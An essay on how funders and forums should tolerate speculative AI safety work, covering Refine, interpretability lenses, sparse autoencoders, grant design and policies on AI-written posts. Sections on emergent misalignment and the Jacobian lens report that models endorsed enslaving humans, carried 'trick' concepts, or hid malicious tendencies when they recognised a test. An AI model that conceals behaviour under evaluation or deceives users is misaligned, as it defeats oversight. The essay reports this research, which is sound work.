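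The idea of a good mistake comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who used it to describe his friend Yutaka Taniyama. The two formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimura wrote that Taniyama had a gift for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction", and that Shimura had tried to imitate him but found it difficult. He also wrote that Taniyama was "by no means a sloppy type", which fits the view that a field should tolerate risk but not carelessness.

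Shimi argues that any one way of looking at a problem eventually stops producing new evidence, so a field needs people who notice different things more than it needs copies of its cleverest member. Shimi says Einstein, for example, was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at seeing what existing physics already implied. Shimi accepts that most unusual ideas will be garbage.

One reader objected that many ideas that looked like garbage at first turned out to be garbage, and asked whether the ideas that later proved valuable had anything recognisable in common. The same reader worried that pushing directly for variety would produce wacky approaches from people who had given up principled thinking too early. Another reader suggested that a few researchers should try to prove that alignment is impossible, since a community that assumes a problem is solvable may never find out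 that it isn't.

The strongest objection is that the historical examples overstate the chance that an odd idea will help AI safety researchers. A strange idea gets into the history of science if it solves any important problem, even one its inventor wasn't trying to solve, whereas AI safety researchers need to solve a particular problem. Even if computational complexity theory grew out of failures to solve hard problems, as Shimi says, it would have been little help to someone who needed one of those problems solved by a deadline.

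### Refine

In 2022 Shimi tested the argument at Conjecture, an alignment start-up. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) sets out the plan for Refine, a three-month incubator for people who might invent their own approaches. Newcomers to alignment usually learn from established researchers and pick up their assumptions. Refine instead gave participants a generalist mentor, Shimi, who would comment on any approach without steering them towards an existing one.

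Participants were to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. In the remaining ten weeks they would repeatedly propose an idea, discuss its assumptions and failings with Shimi, and decide whether to develop or drop it. When they dropped an idea, they had to write about it before starting the next, so other people could learn from the failure. Five established researchers agreed to judge at least some of the output.

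The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the programme. Four of its five participants were from continental Europe and one was from Southeast Asia. Two knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to the field.

Shimi wanted Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas, but reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five participants had one. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. The programme did well by other measures. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

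Shimi blamed the way Refine was run more than the theory behind it. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups for rationalists and effective altruists, two communities that already supply many AI safety researchers, so Refine was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also thought the participants should have started by looking for holes in existing accounts of the alignment problem.

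Refine did not run a second cohort. Running one properly would have taken more work, and a mentoring programme called SERI MATS was already training new alignment researchers and seemed open to using some of Refine's ideas. Shimi wanted to study directly what makes alignment hard, and had also begun to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the next generation to work out what needs doing, which may take too long.

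Other people in the field have replied that Shimi's verdict was too harsh and that the programme was too short. They expect few participants to find a new direction even if everything goes well. They would rather ask whether established researchers think the participants are on their way to finding one.

The numbers support this reply. If each participant had a 5% chance of founding a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none 77% of the time. Even at 20%, the group would produce none about a third of the time. Producing none would be surprising, by the usual one-in-twenty standard, only if each participant's chance were at least about 45%, and nobody should expect that from three months' work. Refine is therefore very weak evidence about whether such programmes can produce rare breakthroughs. It is better evidence that a community looking for unusual thinkers tends to find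 people who already read its websites.

### The logit lens

Some informal work in AI safety, such as the logit lens, has had a large influence. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It passes a long list of numbers through many layers that each change it slightly, then converts the final list into a score for every possible token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the list after earlier layers. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, tried this on the model GPT-2 in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, and the results often looked like rough drafts of the answer. When the correct continuation of "aut" was "autoregressive", the model's earlier prediction was "autoreceptor".

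The post was speculative, since nostalgebraist wasn't sure why the trick worked and offered only a partial explanation. But it was not low-quality. Nostalgebraist shared the code and warned that the lens shows only some of what happens inside the model. After two readers pointed out that a chart was misleading about how the model discards its input, nostalgebraist added new charts and corrected the explanation. A year later, nostalgebraist tried the method on other models.

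A strict referee might have objected to the logit lens because earlier layers need not store information in the same form as the last one. The objection would have been partly right, since *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Researchers responded with improvements such as the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer.

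Anthropic published another successor, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. Its researchers measure how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, and average this effect over 1,000 pieces of text. The average is a matrix, J, which translates the earlier layer's numbers into the form that the last layer uses. If h is the list of numbers at the earlier layer, the two methods calculate

logit lens: softmax(W × norm(h))

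Jacobian lens: softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W converts them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, calls the Jacobian lens "a principled refinement of the logit lens".

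The new lens has already been useful for safety testing. In some tests of Anthropic's models, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout, apparently because the model had recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this recognition, models could show malicious tendencies that they had otherwise concealed. However, the basic lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it works best in the middle layers.

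Researchers still use the logit lens as a quick, rough tool. *MicroLens* (2026) mentions that researchers have used lens readings to argue that multilingual models work partly in English. It combines two lenses with a way to edit the model, so that users can test whether a reading is right. Such tests matter because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the logit lens can show that information is present at a layer, but not that the model uses it.

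### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that tries to separate the concepts again. It describes the network's activity, h, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, D, that it learns during training. Training minimises

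|h − Dz|² + λ|z|

where z records how strongly each entry is active. The first term penalises inaccurate descriptions, and the second penalises descriptions that use too many entries. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this at Conjecture in 2022, a few months after Shimi announced Refine there. They were following up Anthropic's results on superposition. For their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they made artificial data from concepts they had chosen and found that the autoencoder could recover those concepts. *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, a replication of that result, notes that the method had struggled on real models. The replicators shared their code because the original code was proprietary.

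The idea then moved quickly into mainstream research. Sharkey co-authored a paper on it, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at a leading machine learning conference. By mid-2024, other researchers were using the idea on models with billions of parameters.

Several results in 2025 made the method look less impressive. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied it to networks with random connections, which had learned nothing, and the usual measures of quality came out broadly similar to those for trained networks. A good score was therefore poor evidence that researchers had discovered what a model had learned. This doesn't prove that the concepts found in trained networks are imaginary, because patterns in text could show up even in a random network.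 The same year, a Google DeepMind team found that simpler classifiers did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and decided to put less effort into the method.

Barez and colleagues still call sparse autoencoders a standard tool in 2026, but they list serious faults. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, the two versions often share fewer than half of their dictionary entries. An entry that seems to represent words starting with S may not respond to "short", because a more specific entry for that word has taken its place. Barez and colleagues suggest using the method mainly to explore, and say simpler supervised methods may be more reliable when researchers already know what they are looking for.

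The 2022 report was early rather than low-quality. It was labelled as interim and tested the method on cases where the right answer was known. The later use of scores that nobody had compared with a random network deserves more criticism. Interpretability researchers had used a similar control since 2019, when they began giving random labels to a different kind of tool to see how well it could do by chance. A reviewer who demanded such a comparison in 2023 would have improved the research, whereas rejecting the first report because its method didn't yet work on real models might have delayed a useful idea.

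### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues came across emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether language models can describe habits they acquired in training. One of their models had learned to write insecure code, and when they asked it about itself, it rated its own alignment with human values surprisingly low.

They followed this up and published the results in February 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This happened about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and almost never with the original model. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared. So the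 code alone wasn't the cause, and the model seemed to have learned something from the apparent intent behind it.

Other researchers soon found the same effect in much smaller models and with other kinds of training data, such as bad medical advice. OpenAI researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder and found internal features resembling a villainous character. They could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening these features. The method produced this useful result while others were giving up on it. *Nature* published the original finding in January 2026. The Jacobian lens has since picked up the words "secretly" and "trick" inside a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code.

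The first published version had controls and clear measurements, so it was neither low-quality nor very speculative, although nobody could yet explain the effect. The original observation was lucky. To investigate it, the researchers needed enough freedom to drop their plans for a few weeks, much as Capecchi needed freedom to move money between the aims of his grant, but a lower standard for publication would have made no difference.

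The logit lens, the autoencoder report and this finding all came with an easy way for others to check them. That probably helps explain why informal work could spread so fast and why people found its faults within a few years. But all three are well known because they succeeded, so we can't tell from them how many equally careful posts led nowhere.

### Whether there is time to explore

Shimi wrote in 2022 that 5 to 15 years was a tight deadline for solving alignment, and more than four of those years have passed. New ideas usually take years to become useful, so if powerful AI arrives first, a brilliant idea may be worth less than a mediocre method that people can use now.

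Suppose a team can either use an established method that reduces risk by one unit a year or spend three years looking for a better one, with a 10% chance of finding a method that reduces risk by 20 units a year. If the search fails, the team goes back to the established method. After the search, the expected reduction in risk is therefore 2.9 units a year.

| Years remaining | Total from the established method | Expected total from searching first |
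|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 15 | 34.8 |

Searching is the better choice if the team has more than about four and a half years. If it doesn't know how long it has, it needs to consider both how likely each scenario is and how much a given strategy would achieve in it, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends. Searching is better on average unless the team is about 95% sure that it has only four years. If each unit were worth ten times as much in the short scenario, perhaps because the danger would be greater, searching would still be better unless that scenario were more than 64% likely. These thresholds depend heavily on the invented payoff, but the example shows that a team can think a short deadline is likely and still have good reason to search.

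AI systems that do research could also shorten the delay. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people should make partial progress even on projects they cannot hope to finish, because future AI systems could take over. Without that groundwork, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This applies especially to agent foundations, which might otherwise take decades to become practical. Suppose the team in the example does one year of the search itself and AI finishes the other two years' work in three months. With four years remaining, searching is now worth about 8 units, twice as much as the established method.

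One sceptical reader of the post guessed that short deadlines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, and pointed out that the time could go to work on existing models or to policy. The reader also worried that an AI system might build on a mistaken research agenda and entrench its errors. Another thought that the companies with the most computing power might ignore projects their leaders didn't value. A third replied that outside researchers can direct publicly available models themselves, although this would stop working if companies kept their best models private.

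It is also hard to know whether the AI has done the work well. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, examines how such a handover could go wrong. A reader of the essay observed that developers can measure an AI system's capabilities by objective results, such as the revenue it earns, but must rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether it is aligned.

The AI agents that beat experienced researchers at reducing sycophancy and similar faults suggest that AI can make quick progress when a project has a clear measure of success. But the models that ranked safety proposals so poorly in *TASTE* would be bad at choosing which projects deserve the effort. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for questions that people have already stated precisely, so writing clear definitions and problem statements is a good use of a researcher's time even if the deadline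 is short.

### Spreading bets when feedback is weak

Researchers also have trouble telling whether they are making progress. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI safety with poker. A strong professional's advantage over a competent player is only about 5% of the money wagered, and luck can hide it for roughly 100,000 hands. Powerful AI will emerge only once, so nobody will get enough attempts to learn which strategy works.

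The essay warns against relying on whatever is easy to measure in the meantime. During the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's analysts at the US Department of Defense tracked casualties and flights. Their figures improved, but the United States lost the war. Scores on AI benchmarks could mislead people in the same way. The essay recommends that the field invest like a venture capital fund, which backs many companies for about a decade and expects most to fail. It also argues that some projects deserve money because they sound wrong.

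Spreading bets across different projects makes sense as long as one success is enough. If ten projects each have a 10% chance of working, but all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is 10%. If they are independent, it is 65%. The average number of successes is one in both cases, so the benefit comes entirely from making the projects independent.

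The case for giving special treatment to projects that sound wrong seems weaker. If experts can't tell good ideas from bad ones, a strange idea is only as likely to work as a conventional one. Funders can also check whether someone has reasoned carefully even when feedback about results is weak, so weak feedback is no reason to pay for careless projects.

The comparison with venture capital also leaves out that investors eventually find out which of their companies made money. AI safety researchers might produce ten methods, one of which works, and still not know which one. A company could then adopt the cheapest of the ten and announce that its system was safe.

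## How funders and communities can set their tolerance for AI safety research

A funder or forum can decide what to let through by comparing the expected gain from a piece of work with the expected cost of dealing with it. Let p be the chance that the work is valuable, V the gain if it is, and C the cost of handling it if it isn't. The work is worth admitting when

p × V > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / (V + C).

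All three camps could accept this rule, because they disagree mainly about the numbers. The first camp thinks V is enormous and C is small. The second thinks C is larger than it looks. The third thinks careless work has a lower p than careful work on an equally strange idea, and a higher C because people at least learn something from a careful failure.

### A post, a grant and a safety decision

A forum post by an unknown author might have a 2% chance of containing an idea that would save other researchers 200 hours. If it is worthless, 20 readers will spend six minutes each finding that out, or two hours in total. The expected gain is 4 hours and the expected loss is just under 2, so the forum should publish it. On the same figures, it should publish any post with more than about a 1% chance of containing such an idea.

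A $100,000 grant might cost another $5,000 in staff time and have a 5% chance of producing a method worth $5 million. The funder spends the money either way, so V is $5 million minus $105,000. The expected gain is about $245,000 and the expected cost about $100,000, so the grant looks worthwhile. But a funder with a fixed budget also gives up what the money could have done elsewhere. If its other grants produce $3 of value per dollar, the real cost of this one is $315,000. The project would then need a 6.3% chance of success to justify the grant, which is more than the 5% it has.

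The threshold is far higher for a result that a developer will rely on. Suppose a paper reports that a monitor catches dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and the result is 95% likely to hold. By relying on it, a developer could release a system early, which would earn the developer $10 million if the result holds but do $1 billion of harm if it is wrong. The expected gain is $9.5 million and the expected harm is $50 million, so the developer should wait until the result is more than 99% likely to hold. A developer who expected to pay for only $100 million of the harm would need only 91% and would go ahead, so C has to include the harm to everyone else.

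A flood of submissions lowers p and raises C. Suppose AI tools bring the forum ten times as many posts but no more good ones. The chance that a typical post is valuable falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the expected gain falls to 0.4 hours. Readers also take longer to recognize that a fluently written post is worthless. Each might spend 15 minutes on one, which raises C from two hours to five. Either change alone would make a typical post not worth publishing. The good posts are still worth as much as before, so the forum needs a way to pick them out or to reduce the time readers spend on the worthless ones.

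The rule is easy to abuse, because someone who imagines a large enough V can justify almost any project. Estimates of p are also unreliable, as the *TASTE* experiment found for safety proposals. The rule is more useful for finding which number people disagree about than for judging a project.

### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) adopted similar reasoning. In *Hits-based giving*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the funder would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. In one simplified example, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

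The evidence was mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged that these examples might reflect survivorship bias but argued that they didn't come from a huge pool of philanthropists.

Open Philanthropy therefore gave up several common safeguards. It would not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. It also accepted some risk of becoming an echo chamber, since the people whose advice its staff valued most were often friends who shared their worldview. To compensate, staff were to study each field deeply, look for the best counterarguments, and consider the most good and the most harm a project could do. Projects that could do more harm needed more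 checking.

This approach shares the first camp's patience with failure and the third camp's insistence on doing the work properly. Its weakness is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a funder is doing it well. Karnofsky expected that even good hits-based giving would often look overconfident and underinformed. Judging by results takes a long time. Ten grants in a row will all fail about 35% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, and about 82% of the time if each has a 2% chance. Ten failures are therefore only weak evidence of bad judgement.

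### How much money goes to ambitious work

Coefficient Giving has since made its grantmaking much larger and faster. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from a first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

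Requiring fewer approvals should help proposals that divide opinion. Suppose each approver would independently back an odd but good proposal half the time and a bad one a fifth of the time. If three people must agree, 12.5% of the odd but good proposals get funded, and 0.8% of the bad ones. If only two must agree, the figures rise to 25% and 4%. The funder then backs twice as many of the good proposals and five times as many of the bad ones, which is worthwhile only if bad grants do little harm beyond their cost.

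In 2026 Dan Braun, one of the three people who tried sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, wrote on LessWrong that jobs and funding were biased against ambitious safety research. He wanted to thank people who had pursued ambitious directions that hadn't worked out, even if others could see at the time that they probably wouldn't. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the organisation had made around $40 million of grants for more ambitious safety work over the previous year. The grantmaker was counting from memory, thought the count probably missed some grants, and wanted to spend more.

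That sum would be about 11% of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, or 4% of what it expects to commit in 2026. The sum can't include the grant to Resolution, which is four times as large. So the share depends heavily on which projects people call ambitious, and the participants didn't agree on that. Braun counted agent foundations, the theory of deep learning and some interpretability as ambitious. Another participant wasn't excited about more people working on the first two, and thought the field would probably have gained more if interpretability researchers had worked on something else.

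The $40 million also doesn't settle Braun's point about incentives, because a funder can spend generously on ambitious research that still pays less than a researcher's other options. Braun guessed that one independent researcher could earn more than ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety work. Braun later made clear that this wasn't a claim that grantmakers could easily fix the problem.

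Another participant thought the shortage was of people who could judge such proposals. They estimated that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most unusual ones, and that most of those people have strong views and projects of their own. Coefficient Giving likewise names staff time as its main constraint on doing more. If they are right, extra money will go mainly to established people and familiar ideas until funders find more good judges or ways to depend less on expert judgment.

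### Small grants, pilots, people and lotteries

Small grants limit what a funder loses on a failure, but only if reviewing them is also cheap. A $10,000 grant that takes $5,000 of staff time to assess costs the funder $15,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting the systems in which people use AI. It received more than 300 applications, and over 150 external reviewers helped to shortlist 82 of them before a panel chose 20, which works out to more than seven reviewers per grant awarded. Small grants suit the first camp's aim of making many attempts, but that much reviewing cancels part of the advantage.

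Under staged funding, a funder pays for a cheap pilot first and for the full project only if the pilot goes well. If five of 100 ideas would work and each full project costs $500,000, funding them all would cost $10 million per success. Suppose each idea first gets a $20,000 pilot, which 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones pass. Four good ideas and 19 bad ones then go on to the second stage, and the cost per success falls to about $3.4 million. But if only 20% of the good ideas pass as well, the cost per success rises to $12 million, more than the $10 million for funding everything. Pilots therefore suit questions where early results clearly show whether an idea will work. The NIH would have learned nothing from a two-week pilot of Capecchi's gene targeting, which took four years to work.

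Funders can also back people and let them choose their own projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. Its investigators' record is the best evidence for this approach, though it doesn't prove that the approach works. The approach suits the third camp but does little for newcomers, who have no track record.

Researchers also have to believe that they are allowed to fail, as Manso's model implies. In 2026 the organisers of a month-long seminar on alignment theory told its thirty participants that nobody would judge them on their output. The participants didn't believe this at first and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers found it worked better to state openly that the goal was to think about the whole problem rather than to produce anything within the month.

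In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the proposals that fall below a minimum standard, and the funder draws lots among the rest. Suppose 30 proposals pass and there is money for ten. A strange proposal that the panel would have ranked 25th has no chance under ordinary review but a one-in-three chance in the lottery. If its author enters three such rounds, the chance of winning at least once is about 70%, whereas reviewers with a fixed prejudice would reject it every time. The drawback is that the panel's favourite also has only a one-in-three chance. A lottery therefore makes sense where reviewers can identify poor work but can't rank the good work, which is roughly what Cortes and Lawrence found at NeurIPS.

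New Zealand's Health Research Council, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have all tried partial lotteries. When researchers surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme, nearly two-thirds of those who answered found it acceptable. But most said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, which some people had hoped lotteries would reduce. The survey also doesn't show whether the winners' research was any better, which is the question that matters for breakthroughs.

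*A National Institute for High-Reward Research*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes a new US agency to fund competent researchers whose ideas other funders had dismissed as irrelevant or unfashionable. The agency would choose some by lottery, some by staff judgement and some by algorithm, then compare the results. The proposal acknowledges that funding work that reviewers wrongly reject also means funding some work they would have been right to reject. It suggests counting how often researchers report that they have worked on a hard question and not yet found the answer, since a programme in which most projects succeed isn't taking much risk. But a researcher who had done very little could send in the same report, so the agency would still need to look at the work.

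### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shows how a large funder handles these choices. It launched in July 2025 with support from governments, charities and AI companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at a total of £27 million. The fund attracted different approaches. The winners included economists who study incentives, physicists with a new method of training AI models, and a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that is trying to build an AI system with as little agency as possible.

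The Alignment Project's rules are less tolerant of risk. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires a proposal to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a team that is likely to deliver. Innovative means going beyond incremental improvement, and feasible means having a realistic plan for reaching the goals on time and within budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that a proposal must pass on all five criteria, so a brilliant idea can't make up for a shaky plan as it could if reviewers averaged the scores. If a good proposal had an 80% chance of passing each criterion, and the five judgements were independent, it would pass them all only 33% of the time.

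The funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. If a team can't finish, they may stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless there is a good reason. In Manso's model, the best terms for exploratory work are almost the opposite, with a long commitment and patience with early failure. However, a team that runs the planned experiments and finds that the idea doesn't work can still deliver its report and code, so the rules allow negative results. They are harder on a team that discovers halfway through that it should be studying something else.

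Most applicants also learned little from the process. Those on the shortlist could spend several weeks improving their proposals with an expert from the institute, who then had no vote on the outcome. The roughly 700 others got no individual feedback, so they couldn't tell whether their idea was bad, unclear or merely outside the fund's priorities. They also can't count on another try soon. The institute had said a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

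Overall, the fund follows the third camp on competence and leans towards caution on risk. That may be reasonable for public money, but it leaves very speculative projects dependent on other funders, some of which also have restrictions. For example, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* supports four underexplored areas, but sets a much higher bar for projects in those areas that aren't on its list of suggested work.

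### DARPA's two experiments

The US defence research agency DARPA has a reputation for backing long shots, and in 2026 it funded alignment research in two very different ways. One was a set of pilots run by the company AE Studio for six researchers with ideas that might otherwise go untested. Each researcher would give about four hours over two weeks, while AE Studio's engineers did more than 60 hours of work. Applying took less than ten minutes, and the most promising pilot could win a three-month extension. This is an almost pure form of staged funding. Researchers can test an idea with little effort, but the idea has to show some promise within two weeks.

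One LessWrong reader objected that a military would use alignment research to make more dangerous systems, which would make C far larger than the cost of a failed pilot. Another reader pointed out that the money was for basic science, and another argued that the military would build AI systems anyway, with worse alignment if researchers refused to help. They disagreed about whether a *successful* project would do good, which funders can't settle by deciding how much failure to tolerate.

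The larger programme is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the US National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers research on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them resistant to attack. DARPA says the programme is for "high-risk, high-reward research" that neither universities nor AI companies could easily do alone. Projects last 12 months, and the first round capped each budget at $1.5 million.

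AI Forge lets each university submit only one five-page abstract per round. If several arrive, it considers the first that meets the requirements and ignores the rest. This limits the reviewers' workload, but it shifts much of the choice to the universities, which have to endorse the submission. A university will probably back a well-known professor with a solid plan, and an unusual proposal from a junior colleague may never reach DARPA. However, teams can revise their ideas and try again about every six months. AI Forge lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects yet, so there are no results to judge.

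### AI-written posts on LessWrong

Forums make many more decisions than funders do, with less at stake in each. LessWrong's first policy on AI-written text was strict. First-time writers could not use any. Established users could if they added significant value, vouched for everything and spent at least one minute per 50 words. They could also put unedited AI text in a labelled, collapsed section. The policy included an exception for an AI agent with little-known information that would substantially improve humanity's future, which is an extreme case of a large V outweighing a small p.

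In 2026 LessWrong's moderators moved to a somewhat more permissive system, in which established users could publish AI-written text in marked blocks. One user objected that this would still discourage people from experimenting with automated alignment research, because someone who spent weeks guiding an AI model to a good result would see it "placed in the same bin" as thoughtless output. The user wanted moderators to judge the content, not how the author produced it.

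The user also thought the site could be more generous. Moderators seemed to have rejected only about 12 posts by hand for AI writing in six months, while the site had accepted 507 posts in February alone. The user argued that admitting up to 10% of AI-written posts would plausibly be worth it for what the community would learn. But the 12 excluded automatic rejections, which were the vast majority, so the count is weak evidence of how many posts a looser policy would let in.

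A moderator replied that the policy restricted AI writing, not AI research, and asked the user to look through the site's public list of rejected posts and say whether admitting them would improve it. The moderator thought AI models could not yet do alignment research cheaply enough to justify skipping a human expert, who could check the result and either write it up or vouch for it. If they ever could, the moderator expected that the site would have to rethink far more than its posting rules and that the work would probably come from the AI companies first. Consistent with that prediction, Anthropic's AI agents later beat experienced researchers at reducing sycophancy and similar faults, and human researchers wrote up the results.

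The argument about learning is weaker if good AI-written posts are rare. If one in 100 is valuable, a trial of 50 posts would have about a 60% chance of containing none, and the site would need about 300 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. Reading them would take up readers' time. The public list of rejected posts takes up less, because only people who suspect the moderators of missing good work need to look through it. Few journals or grant panels let outsiders check for false negatives so easily. But the list can't include posts that people never wrote because they expected a rejection.

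Another moderator wanted a stricter policy, arguing that people who write their own posts implicitly vouch that each sentence is worth reading, and that AI-written text lacks this assurance. The moderator had also seen obviously AI-written posts of little value reach about 20 points in readers' votes, so voting alone was not a reliable defence.

### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum first asked authors to disclose AI writing. This failed because some people who had used AI only for research added needless warnings, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed they had edited it heavily. On 3 July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) switched to labelling posts automatically with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI model wrote. The three labels range from partly to almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some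 posts with a little AI writing go unlabelled, and authors can check a draft in advance or dispute the result.

The moderators chose to label AI text because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. They didn't ban it because some writers find it a great help. They can still move poor posts off the front page. They found Pangram "remarkably accurate" in private use, which is encouraging, since a LessWrong moderator had warned in 2025 that detection might soon stop working. Moderators can learn that Pangram has wrongly flagged a post when its author complains, but they get no such warning when it misses AI text that they also missed.

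The labels haven't satisfied everyone. One daily reader complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, mostly from brand-new users and often entirely AI-written, and wanted the forum to delete them. This reader liked to give newcomers a chance but couldn't find the real ones. The label was also missing from the full list of posts, so readers had to open a post to see it. This matters because a label reduces C only if people see it before they start reading, and it is easy to fix.

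Another user, who worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly, replied that they often had to either develop an idea with an AI model or not post it at all. This user had belonged to the community for about six years and now felt pushed out. The head of the forum's team gave a similar example, in which two authors had spoken their detailed thoughts aloud and let a model turn them into a good post. A ban would have kept that post off the forum. With a label, it might lose some readers, but anyone who knew the authors could still decide to read it.

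### Rejecting, labelling, ranking and rationing

Both forums combine several instruments, and each tends to fail in its own way.

| Instrument | How it helps | Error it mainly risks | Evidence so far | Whose view it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | Readers spend no time on the post | Losing good ideas from newcomers and people who write with AI | Moderators find most rejected posts poor, but nobody has counted the good ones | Second camp |
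| Labelling | Readers can skip a post quickly | Readers ignore good AI-written posts and trust careless human ones | Detection seems accurate, but readers still complain about volume | First camp, with a concession to the second |
| Ranking by votes | Fewer people see weak posts | Good posts sink before anyone votes, and fluent empty ones rise | Some poor AI-written posts have won votes | First camp |
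| Limiting submissions | Authors have to choose their best work | Authors hold back their strangest work | arXiv's submissions kept rising in the first month of its cap | Second camp |

Rejecting posts is the hardest of these to undo, so it fits cases where a typical post has almost no chance of being valuable and its flaws take a long time to find. Labelling and ranking leave every post available, so mistakes do less harm. But somebody still has to read the unlabelled and unranked posts first, and on a quiet forum that may be the same few volunteers every day. A per-person limit on posts does little against automated accounts, since whoever runs them can open another.

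None of the four assesses whether the work is good. A person can restate an AI model's mistakes in their own words and post them without a label, while a careful researcher who lets a model draft the text will get one. The third camp would rather ask for evidence of care, such as code that others can run, a computer-checked proof or a record of failed attempts. Like Avasthi's proposal for arXiv, this would put conceptual work at a disadvantage.

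The LessWrong user who wanted a looser policy also suggested making authors bear some of the risk. Users with at least 100 points of karma, the site's measure of reputation, could have a credit account for AI-assisted posts and lose their credit if they repeatedly posted rubbish. If, for example, an author lost 10 points for a post that moderators rejected and gained 40 for one that readers valued, posting would make sense only when the chance of success was above 20%. Authors are often the best judges of that chance because they know how much checking went into the work. Neither forum has tried this. It would favour people who already have a reputation, so newcomers would need another way in, perhaps a few attempts that don't require credit and that a moderator reads.
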